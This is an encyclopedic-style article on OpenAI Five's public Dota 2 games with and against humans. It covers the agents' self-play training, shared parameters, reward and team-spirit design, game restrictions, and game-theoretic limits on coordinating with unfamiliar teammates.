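# OpenAI Five's public Dota 2 games with and against human players

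## Dota 2, OpenAI Five and its public games

OpenAI Five was a computer system that played the team video game Dota 2 with five neural-network agents, one for each character on a team. The artificial intelligence company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 by having it play against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, at a live event that OpenAI called the Finals. The event also included a show match in which humans and agents shared teams. From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play against the agents or alongside them in the Arena, an online event run by OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about how the system works comes from the people who built it, Berner, Brockman and colleagues, whose paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is the fullest account.

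### The game

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five play on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and a team wins the game by destroying the other's. Points don't decide the winner, and there is no time limit. A game usually takes about 45 minutes, though some last well over an hour.

Each player controls one character, called a hero, with unique abilities. Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk along the lanes in a constant stream towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Towers guard each lane and fire on enemies within range. A hero who approaches a tower alone takes all of its fire, but friendly creeps walking ahead of the hero can absorb it. Teams therefore tend to advance with their creeps, one tower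 at a time.

Heroes start weak and grow stronger during the game. They earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes and destroying buildings, and spend it on items. They also gain experience from fighting, which improves their abilities. Berner and colleagues write that a hero who struggles to kill a single creep early on can often kill many with one stroke by the end. A hero who dies returns to the base after a delay, and the team is one hero short until then.

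A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and the "fog of war" hides the rest. Players can place wards, which reveal the area around them, but never enough to see the whole map. When several enemy heroes disappear from view, a good player has to guess what they are doing. They may be gathering for an attack or fighting Roshan, a powerful neutral monster whose defeat earns a valuable item.

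Teammates must coordinate who collects gold and when to fight. Gold is scarce, players cannot hand it to each other, and only the hero who strikes the last blow on a creep collects the gold for it. Human teams usually let one or two heroes take most of it, because some heroes become very strong once they own expensive items. The other heroes, called supports, leave that gold to them, protect them and buy the wards. Fights are harder to coordinate. Three heroes who attack five will normally lose, so a player who starts a fight needs to know whether teammates are close enough and willing to join. Many abilities also work best in sequence. For example, one hero holds an enemy in place for a second or two, and another has to strike within that time. The right move for one player often depends on what the other four are about to do. Humans coordinate by talking, signalling on the map and following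 conventions learned over years of play. In the post that introduced the five-agent system, OpenAI (2018) noted that its heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel.

Before the game, the teams take turns choosing their heroes, a stage called the draft. Heroes strengthen or weaken one another in complicated ways, and a team that drafts poorly can start the game at a serious disadvantage.

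### The agents

OpenAI trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and adjusts itself to make actions with good consequences more likely. Training adjusted a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numerical settings called parameters. The agents received rewards for winning and for smaller gains along the way, such as earning gold and damaging towers.

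Training produces a policy, which Berner and colleagues define as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The policy is written π_θ(a | o₁, …, o_t), the probability that an agent takes action *a* at step *t* after observations o₁ to o_t, where θ stands for the network's parameters, about 159 million in the final version. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the agents acted on every fourth frame, so they made 7.5 decisions a second, or roughly 20,000 in a game. At each step the network used the latest observation and its memory of earlier ones to compute the probabilities. The program then drew one action at random according to those probabilities, such as moving to a location, attacking a unit or using an ability. Five copies of the network, with identical parameters, controlled the five heroes, and an extra input identified the hero each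 copy controlled.

OpenAI Five trained through self-play, in which a policy plays against its current or earlier versions. The agents started from random parameters and never studied recordings of human games. Berner and colleagues name only one use of human data. The program varied the items that heroes carried in training games by sampling from what human players usually buy for each hero.

The parameters θ changed continually during training but stayed fixed during games with people, when the program passed observations through the network and sampled actions. Engineers call such parameters frozen. A policy with frozen parameters does not learn during a game, but it can still respond to events, since the network's memory lets an agent take account of an enemy who vanished a minute ago. A human who falls for a trick may recognise it the next time, whereas a frozen policy assigns the same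 probabilities to its actions each time it meets the same situation. It may still act differently each time because it samples from those probabilities.

The training run continued after the Finals, until 22 April, so OpenAI could have loaded newer parameters between public games. Even then, the updates would have come from self-play, not from anything the human players did.

### Limits on the games

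OpenAI Five only ever played a restricted version of Dota 2. The full game had 117 heroes in 2019, but OpenAI Five supported 17, and the people who played with or against it had to choose from the same 17. Berner and colleagues count 4,900,896 possible pairings of two five-hero teams from this pool, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all before the draft. With all 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion. The restriction probably favoured the agents, because they had encountered every available hero many times in training, while professionals could not use their knowledge of the other 100.

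OpenAI tried to widen the pool of heroes by training for several weeks with up to 25, according to its post on the Finals (OpenAI, 2019). The system reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the larger pool, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI also dropped an eighteenth hero, Lich, after a game update significantly changed his abilities. Berner and colleagues report a more encouraging experiment, in which a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20 per cent, though they allow that the slowdown could grow later in training. The attempt with 25 heroes suggests that it might, although OpenAI had not established the cause of the slow progress when it wrote the post.

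The other formal restriction excluded four items and power-ups that let a player temporarily control several units at once: Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon. OpenAI left them out to avoid the engineering work of teaching an agent to control more than one unit.

Earlier versions played under much tighter rules, which affects comparisons between dates. In June 2018 both teams used the same five heroes, and neither could place wards, fight Roshan or use items that make a hero invisible. OpenAI lifted those bans for its August 2018 match and raised the pool to 18 heroes, but still gave each team five invulnerable couriers. A courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to a hero, and in the normal game at that time each team had one, which the enemy could kill. With five, the agents had a steady supply of healing items and could keep attacking when a human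 team would have had to retreat. OpenAI removed this advantage later that month, after only six days of training under the normal rule.

The agents also received the state of the game through a program interface instead of a screen. At each step it supplied about 16,000 numbers, including positions, health, items and the time until an ability was ready again. OpenAI took care to include only information that a human player could obtain, but an agent received all of it at every step, while a human has to move the view around the map and click on units to read their details. OpenAI chose the interface because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power. Berner and colleagues did not believe that this introduced significant bias into comparisons with humans. That is a judgement, though, and the advantage seems most likely to matter in a crowded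 fight, where a human cannot inspect ten heroes at once. The two sides were closer in reaction speed. The final agents took 217 milliseconds on average to respond to an event, while a human typically takes about 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal.

Hand-written rules, not the policy, decided which items a hero bought and in what order, which abilities it improved first, which items it kept ready for use, and where the courier went. In games against people, the main purchases followed a fixed schedule for each hero, so an agent could not switch to a different item to counter the enemy's heroes or to avoid overlap with a human teammate's purchases.

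### From the one-on-one bot to the Arena

OpenAI first publicly showed results from its Dota 2 work in 2017, with a simpler system that played a one-on-one version of the game.

- **11 August 2017.** The one-on-one bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International, the game's annual world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the post published that day, set out the next goal: a team of bots able to "compete and collaborate with the top human teams".
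- **The same week.** OpenAI let visitors at the tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. Some succeeded. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes one method, in which a player lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map, again and again, until its undefended side lost a tower.
- **June 2018.** OpenAI presented the five-agent system, which had begun to defeat amateur teams under the early restrictions. The long training run that led to the final version started on 30 June.
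- **5 August 2018.** The agents played a public match in San Francisco, the Benchmark, against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) used the occasion to show that the system could also draft its own heroes.
- **22–23 August 2018.** OpenAI Five played two games at The International, one against the professional team paiN Gaming and one against a team of Chinese star players.
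- **October 2018 to February 2019.** Three professional teams, Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance, played private test matches.
- **13 April 2019.** At the Finals, OpenAI Five played OG, and mixed teams of humans and agents played the show match. Eight days earlier OpenAI had moved the system to a new version of the game.
- **15 April 2019.** OpenAI announced that it was retiring OpenAI Five "as a competitor".
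- **18–21 April 2019.** The Arena ran online, with a competitive mode and a cooperative mode. On the announced schedule it was open for 78 hours, from Thursday evening to just before midnight on Sunday, Pacific time.
- **22 April 2019.** OpenAI switched the system off.

In these events, the same agents played both against humans and alongside them. In training, their opponents had all been current or earlier versions of their own policy, and their teammates had all been copies of it. The games against humans tested whether skill gained this way held up against professionals, and then against thousands of members of the public who were free to look for weaknesses. The games with human teammates tested how well the agents played with someone who did not share their policy and had learned the game from other people.

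## Training with copies of itself as teammates and opponents

By the Finals, the agents had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against themselves, according to OpenAI's post on the event. OpenAI's staff influenced these games by choosing what to reward, which old versions to use as opponents, what to randomise and which decisions to leave to hand-written rules.

### One network, five heroes

All five agents used the same parameters, about 84 per cent of which belonged to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. Each agent kept its own list, and so its own record of the game.

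The agents also received almost the same observations. Dota 2 shares vision across a team, so the program passed whatever one hero could see to all five agents. According to Berner and colleagues, the few inputs that differed were the terrain around the agent's own hero, the agent's previous action, and some quantities measured from that hero, such as its distance to each unit and whether that unit was attacking it. A numerical description identified each agent's hero, which let the same function play Sniper for one agent and Crystal Maiden for another.

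Training used the experience of all five heroes to update a single set of parameters, so an update based on Sniper's part in a fight changed how every other hero played. Worker machines ran the games and sent off about 30 seconds of play at a time. Other machines then updated the parameters by comparing the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. Because the heroes shared parameters, an agent never had a teammate that was more or less skilled than itself or had different habits.

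This arrangement allows a good deal of coordination without messages. Suppose two agents stand near an enemy tower when a lone defender appears. Both apply the same function to nearly the same inputs, and training has favoured parameters under which both attack when a joint attack is worthwhile. Irpan (2018), blogging two days after OpenAI introduced the system, had expected the game to require at least some communication, such as each agent receiving the actions the others had just taken. He noted that the agents didn't get this information and that a shared reward was the only direct encouragement for teamwork.

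Berner and colleagues later found signs that the agents' plans matched. They trained small additional networks to predict, from an agent's memory, whether its hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. For several attacks in the first game against OG, the networks correctly predicted that all five heroes would take part. When the predictions left out one or two heroes, those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. This evidence comes from a single game and a team made up entirely of copies.

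### The cross-hero pool

The agents did share some information inside the network. A diagram of the system that OpenAI (2018) released the day after the Benchmark already contains the link, which Berner and colleagues call the "cross-hero pool". For each agent, the network first condensed the observations and the description of the hero into a vector, a long list of numbers. The program then compared the five agents' vectors, position by position, over the first quarter of their length. At each of these positions it gave all five agents the largest of the five values:

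x′ᵢₖ = max(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, x₃ₖ, x₄ₖ, x₅ₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the value at position *k* for agent *i*, and x′ᵢₖ is the value that replaces it. If the five agents had 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.3 at some position, all five would get 0.7. The other three quarters of each vector did not change, and the result went into the agent's LSTM. In the August 2018 version, the vector had 2,048 values, and the program pooled 512 of them.

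The pool was meant to let each agent respond to inputs that only a teammate received. Those inputs include the teammate's previous action, so the pool could in principle carry the information Irpan had expected, though compressed and without a label for the agent it came from. It is unclear how much this mattered, because Berner and colleagues did not test the system without the inputs that differed between agents. They allow that the agents may not have needed those inputs at all.

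On a team of five agents, an agent filled every place in the pool. On a mixed team, humans controlled some of the heroes, and neither Berner and colleagues nor OpenAI's posts and diagram explain what filled the humans' places. The program could have run the first part of the network for a human's hero too, since nearly all the inputs come from the state of the game. The difficult input would have been the previous action, which the network took in the format of its own actions. The program could also have taken the maximum over the agents alone, or put zeros in the empty places. Either of these last two methods would have given the remaining agents some values unlike those they had in training. An agent's mistake on a mixed team could therefore have come partly from altered inputs, not only from an unfamiliar partner.

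### No marker for humans

Berner and colleagues publish a full table of the agents' observations. For every unit, the table includes whether it belongs to the agent's team and whether it is neutral, but not whether a human or a program controls it. The table also has no entry for chat messages or signals on the map.

The agents received more detail about allied heroes than about enemies. Some of it described the game, such as an ally's gold, free item slots and nearby terrain. The training program itself supplied the ally's assigned lane, the settings of its purchasing script and the next item it would buy. The program could read that next item from an agent's script, but a human teammate had no script, and Berner and colleagues do not state what the program entered instead.

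A blank or unusual value in one of these entries might have set a human's hero apart from the start of the game. Otherwise the agents could tell humans from copies only by their behaviour. Even such a value would have been of little use to the policy, because no training game had linked it to a different style of play. The entries for enemy heroes also did not distinguish a professional from an earlier version of the policy.

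### Rewards and team spirit

A reward for winning does little to show which of a hero's many decisions were good, so OpenAI also rewarded events that experienced players regard as progress. These rewards brought human ideas about good play into the training. Staff who knew the game set the reward values at the start of the project and made only small changes afterwards.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
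|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the outermost towers | +2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier to the enemy | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

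A kill carries a penalty, but it also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, so the total reward for a kill stays positive.

The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where *T* is the time in minutes since the start of the game. Heroes gain far more per minute late in the game than early on, so without this correction the late game would have dominated the training. A tower that falls after 30 minutes earns about a fifth of its listed value. The program also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI explained in June 2018 that this kept the agents from finding situations that benefit both teams. Since copies of one policy played on both sides, they might otherwise have learned to collect gold without fighting each other.

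Rewards for individual heroes create a problem for teamwork. A hero that dies to save a teammate bears the whole penalty, while the teammate collects whatever the rescue made possible. OpenAI dealt with this through a parameter called team spirit, written τ, which sets how much of each hero's reward comes from the team's average:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero *i* earned itself, ρ̄ is the average of the five heroes' rewards, and rᵢ is the reward used in training. Suppose one hero dies (a reward of −1) so that a teammate can gain 500 gold (a reward of 500 × 0.006 = +3). The other three heroes get nothing, so the average is (−1 + 3) / 5 = 0.4.

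| Team spirit τ | Hero who dies | Teammate who gains the gold | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | +2.22 | +0.12 |
| 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.92 | +0.32 |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Team spirit changes how reward is distributed among the heroes, but not the team's total. In this example, the dying hero gains from the trade once τ exceeds about 0.71.

The example leaves out the time scaling, the subtraction of the enemies' average reward, and the reward for changes in health. A hero who goes from full health to death loses another 2 points from the health reward at that moment, which would cancel the team's gain in the example. So even at τ = 1, training would favour a sacrifice only if it achieved something substantial. Still, the formula could plausibly explain the self-sacrifice that some human teammates later described in the agents.

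In training, though, the teammate who benefited was always another copy of the agent, equally able to use the gold or the escape. Because its parameters were frozen during public games, an agent could keep making such trades for a human who wasted the benefit.

### How team spirit changed during training

In the run that produced OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0. They wanted the agents to end up playing for the team, but when all five heroes share every reward equally (τ = 1), an agent that stands idle receives as much as the one that wins a fight, and it takes many games to work out whose actions helped. A lower τ gives each agent clearer information about its own actions while it learns to move, attack and use its abilities.

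Team spirit was probably at 1.0 for at least the last four and a half months before the Finals. Berner and colleagues say they added the Divine Rapier item only after raising team spirit to 1, and they date that addition to 28 November 2018.

Berner and colleagues also compared different values of τ in short training runs. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The run with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. The runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run with 0.5 was fastest at ratings of 150 and 175. They expected τ = 1 to do best later in training, since it matches the goal of winning as a team, but these runs ended far too early to test that.

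A second full training run casts some doubt on the need for complete reward sharing. After the Arena, OpenAI trained a new system, Rerun, from the beginning with the final version of its code. OpenAI planned to raise τ to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level while τ was still 0.8, and it went on to win more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This shows that a team of copies can play at that level without sharing all its rewards. It does not show that 0.8 is the better value, because the two runs differed in other ways, above all in the many changes made to OpenAI Five during training. Nobody reported comparing the two values with human teammates.

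In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards, leaving only the one for winning or losing. The agents learned much more slowly and played the opening less well, but they still reached a rating of 155 and appeared to coordinate their fights near the end of the game.

### Opponents from earlier in the run

OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against the latest version of itself and 20 per cent against past versions. OpenAI used past versions to prevent what it called strategy collapse. A policy that only has to beat its latest version can win with a narrow set of strategies, and may then forget how to counter strategies it used to handle well.

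The program did not pick past versions evenly, because most very old ones were too weak to be useful. It gave each past version *i* a quality score qᵢ and picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. At every tenth iteration (an iteration was 32 updates of the parameters) it added the current version to the collection, with a score equal to the highest one there. Whenever the current policy beat a past version, the program lowered that version's score:

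qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

*N* is the number of past versions and η is a constant, 0.01. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. For example, with 100 equally likely versions, one defeat lowers the losing version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1 per cent less likely to appear again.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the program picking some versions more often than others. It picks version *i* in a share pᵢ of these games, so over many games that version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current policy beats it. The program soon stopped using opponents that always lost and kept those that still won some games.

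By early April 2019 the run had passed 220,000 iterations. With one new version every ten iterations, there were about 22,000 possible opponents, which differed in style as well as skill. According to Berner and colleagues, early versions sought large group fights and fell behind if the enemy avoided those fights. Later versions gave more gold to their strongest heroes and avoided fights when they were losing.

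All these opponents nevertheless came from one line of development, with largely the same rewards and the same kind of scripted purchases. The research company DeepMind instead trained a league of agents for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, and trained some of them specifically to beat certain others. OpenAI Five had no opponents of that kind. A strategy that none of its versions had found effective could be entirely new to it, even if a human might easily think of it.

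### Randomised training games

OpenAI also varied the conditions of the game, and its earlier work suggested that this would help against people. In March 2017 its first one-on-one agent could beat other programs but "got confused against humans", as OpenAI put it. Staff began to vary the health, speed and starting level of units during training, and the agent started to beat people. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the variation, and he began to lose. These are the developers' recollections, not controlled comparisons, so other improvements to the agent may have contributed.

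The five-agent system kept these variations and added more. In every training game the program:

- drew both teams at random from the available heroes, so that the agents learned to play with and against many combinations;
- changed the heroes' starting gold, experience, armour, speed and other attributes by small random amounts;
- added, removed or swapped some of the items on each hero's shopping list;
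- gave Roshan anything between no health and full health, because agents that always lost to him early on would have learned to stay away for good.

At one stage of training, the agents began walking down a single lane as a group of five and fighting whoever came. This earned quick rewards but left the gold in the other two lanes uncollected. To discourage this, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to one or more lanes and penalized it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. But in a later comparison, Berner and colleagues found that the lane assignments had made little difference.

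Berner and colleagues also describe a weakness in the random shopping lists. A hero with randomly altered items is usually weaker than one with the standard set, so the agents met unusual items mostly on weakened opponents. Humans generally have a reason for buying an unusual item. They report that the agents nonetheless coped well with the range of items people chose.

All of these methods changed the situations an opponent faced, but its decisions still came from some version of OpenAI's policy.

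### No comparable variety among teammates

Past versions of the agent appeared only as opponents. Berner and colleagues describe no games in which an agent played alongside an older version of itself, a separately trained policy or a human. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that it had trained the system with copies controlling all the heroes. The heroes, items, lanes and starting strength of an agent's four teammates varied from game to game, but the teammates always had the same parameters as the agent.

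Some variation came from chance, since the agents sampled their actions. OpenAI encouraged this with a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which it reduced to a tenth of its initial value over the run, so teammates were erratic early in training and more consistent later. A teammate who occasionally makes a random move is still very different from one with settled habits of its own. Human players, for instance, tend to stay in one part of the map and save their most powerful abilities for a better moment. The final agents moved between lanes far more often and used such abilities more readily.

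OpenAI briefly tried to vary how the agents treated one another by choosing one of four values of team spirit at random for each game and telling the agents which one applied. It hoped for some very selfless games and some very selfish ones, but soon decided that this was not helping and fixed the value again. Even during this trial, all the agents in a game followed the same policy.

Teammates' behaviour strongly affected what the agents learned. One example involves buyback, in which a player pays gold to bring a dead hero back immediately. A script originally decided when to use it. When OpenAI first gave the policy this decision in every game, the agents used buyback badly. According to Berner and colleagues, the agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which allies and enemies often misused buyback, and their overall skill fell significantly. OpenAI went back and introduced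 the change gradually, starting with a small share of the games.

The agents could adapt in this case because they were still training. They could not do so in a public game, and an agent that had never had an unfamiliar teammate had not been rewarded in training for adjusting to one. OpenAI considered a cooperative match for The International in August 2018 but assumed that the agents would need dedicated training for it. There had been an early sign that they might not need it. The World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (July 2018) reports in one sentence that the agents kept cooperating when a human replaced one of them, but it gives no details of the game or of how well the team did.

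### Purchases, wards and the courier

Some of an agent's behaviour towards its teammates came from scripts rather than training. OpenAI started the project with scripts for many decisions and handed those decisions over to the policy one by one, stopping when the system was strong enough without further changes. On teams that mixed humans and agents, the remaining scripts determined much of how the team spent its money and received its items.

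The purchasing script kept each agent stocked with a fixed selection of consumable items, such as those that heal a hero once, and stopped buying them after a certain point in the game. The policy controlled when the agent used them, and from December 2018 the agent could also use them on an ally. The script bought more expensive items on fixed schedules, which probably looked familiar to experienced players, since Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for guides and builds.

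Human teams customarily leave the buying of wards to the players with the least money, and OpenAI's script imitated this. A small network used each agent's memory to predict where its hero would rank in total wealth within the team at the end of the game, from first to fifth, and the script used these predictions to decide which agents should buy wards. If a human teammate seemed likely to finish last, the network might have ranked the agents in the top four, and the script might then have left the wards to the human. Berner and colleagues do not explain how the rule worked on a mixed team, so it is unknown whether this happened.

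A script moved the courier between a limited number of states according to fixed rules, and a human player had to share that courier with the agents. Two human players can agree in a few words whose delivery is more urgent, but the agents had no input through which a human could ask for priority.

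## What game theory predicts about unfamiliar opponents and teammates

OpenAI Five had trained with copies of itself on both sides, so human opponents and human teammates were equally new to it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, still gives reasons to expect it to cope better with the opponents. A good enough strategy in a contest between two players is safe against any opponent, but a strategy in a cooperative game can work perfectly with one partner and fail completely with the next.

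### A strategy that is safe against any opponent

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. These strategies may be mixed, which means that they choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as OpenAI Five's policy did. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every such game with a finite number of actions

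max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

This is the minimax theorem. The left expression is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows *x* and replies optimally. The middle expression is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Their common value, *v*, is called the value of the game.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Each player puts down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. The first player wins 1 if the pennies match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability *p*. The first player's average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against an opponent who always shows heads, and 1 − 2p against one who always shows tails. One of these is negative unless p = 1/2, when both are 0. Any other opponent mixes heads and tails, so the average payoff at p = 1/2 is still 0. Tossing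 a fair coin therefore guarantees the first player an average payoff of 0, the value of the game, even if the opponent knows that the player is tossing a coin.

If both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. A game may have several, but in a two-player zero-sum game they are interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, then so are (x, y′) and (x′, y), and all of them give the same payoff (Iimura, 2024, *On the team-maxmin equilibria*). It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium a training run finds. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses this to explain why self-play has worked so well in chess, Go and poker, even though the resulting play often looks artificial.

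Self-play reaches an equilibrium when no change to the policy would improve its results against the unchanged version. If a coin toss decides who plays which side, the game is the same for both players and its value is 0. An equilibrium policy would then do at least as well as any opponent on average.

This is only a minimum. A player who flips a fair coin also breaks even against someone who always shows heads, while a player who noticed this would win every time.

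### Partners with different conventions

In a game of common interest, the players receive the same payoff. The simplest example has two players who each choose Left or Right without communicating. Both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

| | Partner chooses Left | Partner chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player chooses Right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two copies of a policy play this game, and each chooses Left with probability *p*. Choosing Left then scores *p* on average, and choosing Right scores 1 − *p*. If *p* starts at 0.51, Left has a slightly higher average score, so training raises *p*. This increases Left's advantage, and *p* keeps rising until both copies always choose Left. A run that starts at 0.49 ends with both copies always choosing Right. Each policy scores 1 with its own copy, but a policy from the first run scores 0 with one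 from the second. The training scores don't show this mismatch, because both runs end with a perfect score.

The equilibria of this game are not interchangeable. A player who chose by tossing a coin would score 1/2 on average with any partner, but self-play moves away from random choice because two copies with a fixed habit score 1.

Habits of this kind are conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one solution. Driving on the left is an example. In Dota 2, two allied heroes might each be able to stun an enemy for two seconds. If both do it at once, they waste one stun, and if each waits for the other, the enemy escapes. Either hero could go first, as long as both players expect the same one to.

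Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the general problem zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. An agent has to cooperate, without further training, with a partner it never met in training. Their strict version assumes that separate designers prepare both partners for exactly this situation. They distinguish it from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent learns about its partners while playing with them. OpenAI Five's games with humans fit the broad definition but not the strict one, since the humans had learned Dota 2 from other people and could adjust to the agents as they played.

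Another game from the same paper shows that more self-play does not necessarily help. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they receive 1 point for any of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies can earn the full point there. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9. The best policy for playing with a copy therefore does poorly with a stranger, and self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer the odd lever.

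### When five players count as one

Dota 2 combines the two kinds of game because the teams have opposite interests and teammates share a common one. The minimax theorem applies directly if each team acts as a single player. According to *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025), acting as a single player requires teammates to have the same payoff and be able to correlate their strategies, which means making their random choices together.

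OpenAI Five met the payoff condition once team spirit reached 1, because teammates then had equal rewards and the two teams' rewards summed to zero. But most of these rewards were for intermediate gains, so a strategy that is safe in terms of reward may be less safe in terms of winning.

*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) illustrates the need for correlation with a three-penny game. Two teammates and one opponent each show a penny, and the team scores 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. If the teammates show heads independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, the team wins with probability *ab* against heads and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) against tails. They do best by each tossing a fair coin, which guarantees an expected score of 1/4. If they can both follow a single fair coin toss hidden from the opponent, they can guarantee 1/2.

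Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams without a shared coin. In their model, *n* teammates with the same payoff face one adversary. They may agree on their strategies beforehand, but each then makes random choices alone. The team chooses the strategies x₁*, …, xₙ* that maximise its payoff against the adversary's best reply:

min_y u(x₁*, …, xₙ*, y) = max over x₁, …, xₙ of min_y u(x₁, …, xₙ, y)

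They proved that such strategies exist in every finite game and always form part of a Nash equilibrium, called a team-maxmin equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. In the game with three pennies, the teammates play this equilibrium by flipping two independent coins, which gives them an expected payoff of 1/4. The team can still guarantee itself a payoff against every adversary, but that payoff may be lower than what a single player could guarantee.

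The difference can be very large for two teams of five. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) describes a game in which each player shows one side of a penny. A team whose pennies all show the same side beats a team whose pennies don't. If both teams' pennies all match, the first team wins when the two teams show the same side, and the second wins when they show different sides. If neither team's pennies all match, they tie. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A team whose members share a secret coin toss can secure an average of 0. If the first team's members toss separately, the second team can show five heads and lose only when all five coins also come up heads, which happens once in 32 times. The first team then loses 15/16 of a point on average, and no other set of independent strategies secures more. Schulman and Vazirani built this game to produce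 a large gap, so it doesn't indicate how large the gap is in Dota 2.

OpenAI Five probably acted more like a single player than like five players randomizing independently. The agents' shared parameters served as a plan agreed in advance. Each hero's random choices were separate, but once one hero moved, the others could see its choice at their next decision, a fraction of a second later. The fog of war often hid that movement from the enemy, so the agents could have used their moves as a private signal, in addition to any information shared through the cross-hero pool. Nobody has measured how close this brought them to the payoff of a perfectly coordinated team.

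### What changes when a human joins the team

Suppose five agents do have strategies that secure *v* against every opponent:

u(x₁*, x₂*, x₃*, x₄*, x₅*, y) ≥ v for every y

The inequality holds for any opponent strategy *y*, but it assumes that the teammates' strategies are fixed. If a human with strategy *h* replaces the fifth agent, the team's payoff becomes u(x₁*, x₂*, x₃*, x₄*, h, y), and the inequality no longer gives it a lower limit. The definition of an equilibrium gives only an upper limit, which applies when the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. The team with the human can then do no better than *v*, because no teammate can raise the payoff by changing strategy alone.

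In the game with three pennies, two copies with a shared coin secure 1/2. If a human who tosses a separate coin replaces one of them, the team secures only 1/4. If the human always shows heads, the opponent can always show tails, and the team never wins.

A mixed team could still play well, because a human might make the same choices as the missing agent, or the opponents might fail to exploit the difference. But the theory no longer offers any guarantee, even if the four remaining agents play exactly as they did in training.

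### Why exploits remain possible

The guarantee against opponents holds only if self-play has reached an equilibrium, which it may not have. In matching pennies, if the first player shows heads too often, the second learns to show tails. The first then switches to tails and the second to heads, and they can keep cycling without settling on even odds. OpenAI included past versions of the policy as opponents partly to prevent such cycles, but this does not prove that the policy reached an equilibrium.

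Teams make the problem harder. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) analysed a version of matching pennies with two players on each side and a penalty for teammates who fail to coordinate. Four standard learning methods failed to settle at the equilibrium even when they started close to it, though a modified method did converge under some conditions. The result is a reason for caution about learning in team games, but it doesn't show that OpenAI Five's training had this problem, because none of the four methods was the algorithm used to train it.

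*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result. In a one-against-one zero-sum game, a computer can find an equilibrium in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. With two players on each side, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as in games without any zero-sum structure. Nobody knows a fast method for all such games. This is a worst-case result, so a particular game may be much easier.

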